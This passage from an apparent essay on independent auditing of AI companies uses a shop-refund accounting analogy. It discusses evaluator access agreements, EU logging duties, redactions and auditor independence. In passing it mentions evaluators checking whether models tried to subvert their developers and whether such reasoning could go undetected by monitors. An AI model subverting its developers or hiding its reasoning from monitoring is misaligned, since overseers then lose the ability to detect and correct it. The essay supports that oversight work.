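OpenAI has since agreed to something similar with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. They will assess claims including that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any such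 attempt would be detectable. If that reasoning could go undetected, finding no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there were none.

### Legal duties to log and to audit

The law has gone further in requiring logs than in requiring outsiders to read them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, a duty that now applies from December 2027. A firm could meet this duty even if nobody ever compared the log with its bank's ledger.

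An Illinois state law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits make log retention important. The EU Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs. If a firm under any law kept its logs for only six months and was audited once a year, half the year's entries could be gone. The auditor could still get the bank's ledger for those months, but would have no log entries to reconcile it with.

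The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a principle of auditability. It is an agreement on research priorities and has no legal force, but it may influence what later standards require developers to build.

Developers have also made voluntary promises. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi welcomes them but argues they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees.

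### Auditors who depend on the company

An outsider can reconcile only the records they can get. Companies decide whether to give organisations such as METR access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and these organisations are far less independent than bank examiners. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there had become roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so the public can't check the conclusion.

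Other reviews have drawn on less evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusion. But a review of this kind is closer to checking entry 8 for contradictions than to asking the bank, because it can find a weak argument in the report but not an incident that the report leaves out.

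OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the Hugging Face investigation. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase other passages. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called such terms extremely restrictive and asked for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

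Contracts can reduce this problem. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Similarly, if the shop refused to let an auditor contact the bank, an opinion stating that the auditor was not allowed to see the ledger would be more useful to the shop's manager than one that left the ledger out.

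Money can also compromise an auditor, and declining a fee solves only part of that problem. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but companies give it access and free credits to use their models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of these credits in the Hugging Face investigation. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if unpaid. A legal right of access would weaken that reason, as would having a third party appoint and pay the auditor.

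### Who audits the auditor

Suppose the shop's accountant reports that C received $80 too much. The manager could hire a second accountant to check the first, then a third to check the second. Logically, this could go on forever, but three things can make each further check cheaper or less necessary.

Published methods let a reader see where an audit might be wrong without repeating all of it. Because the Hugging Face investigators explained how they selected transcripts and traced messages, a reader can see that their 95% figure applies to the message board and not to every channel the agents used. Corrections should also be public, as Dubach argues about OpenAI, which updated its account of the incident several times. A dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew and when, which a silent change would hide.

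Repeatable checks are stronger, because a second person can get the answer without trusting the first. Anyone with the log and the ledger can subtract $440 from $520. Repeating a check also takes less work. The first auditor had to find the right records and match them, while the second may need only a few minutes to confirm the four matches. But only people who can get the data can repeat a check, so nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat a calculation that depends on the redacted evidence.

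Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when nobody repeats the work. An accountant who signed the refund opinion without opening the ledger might have to compensate the shop. But liability works only if someone later discovers the error and can show that a competent auditor would have avoided it. That is easy for a missed $80 and much harder for a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developers. Liability can also lead auditors to write opinions so narrow that they are never wrong.

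The lack of agreed standards is the larger obstacle for AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is ahead of the science. Companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that developers need to publish the evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. The lack of standards is a serious objection to audits of overall risk, but a less serious one to audits of what an agent did, because an accountant can already test a claim such as "Each customer received one refund of at most $200."

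The accountant still has to trust the bank, which might have recorded a payment that never arrived. C's own bank statement would help settle whether the payment arrived, but C has no duty to show it to anyone.
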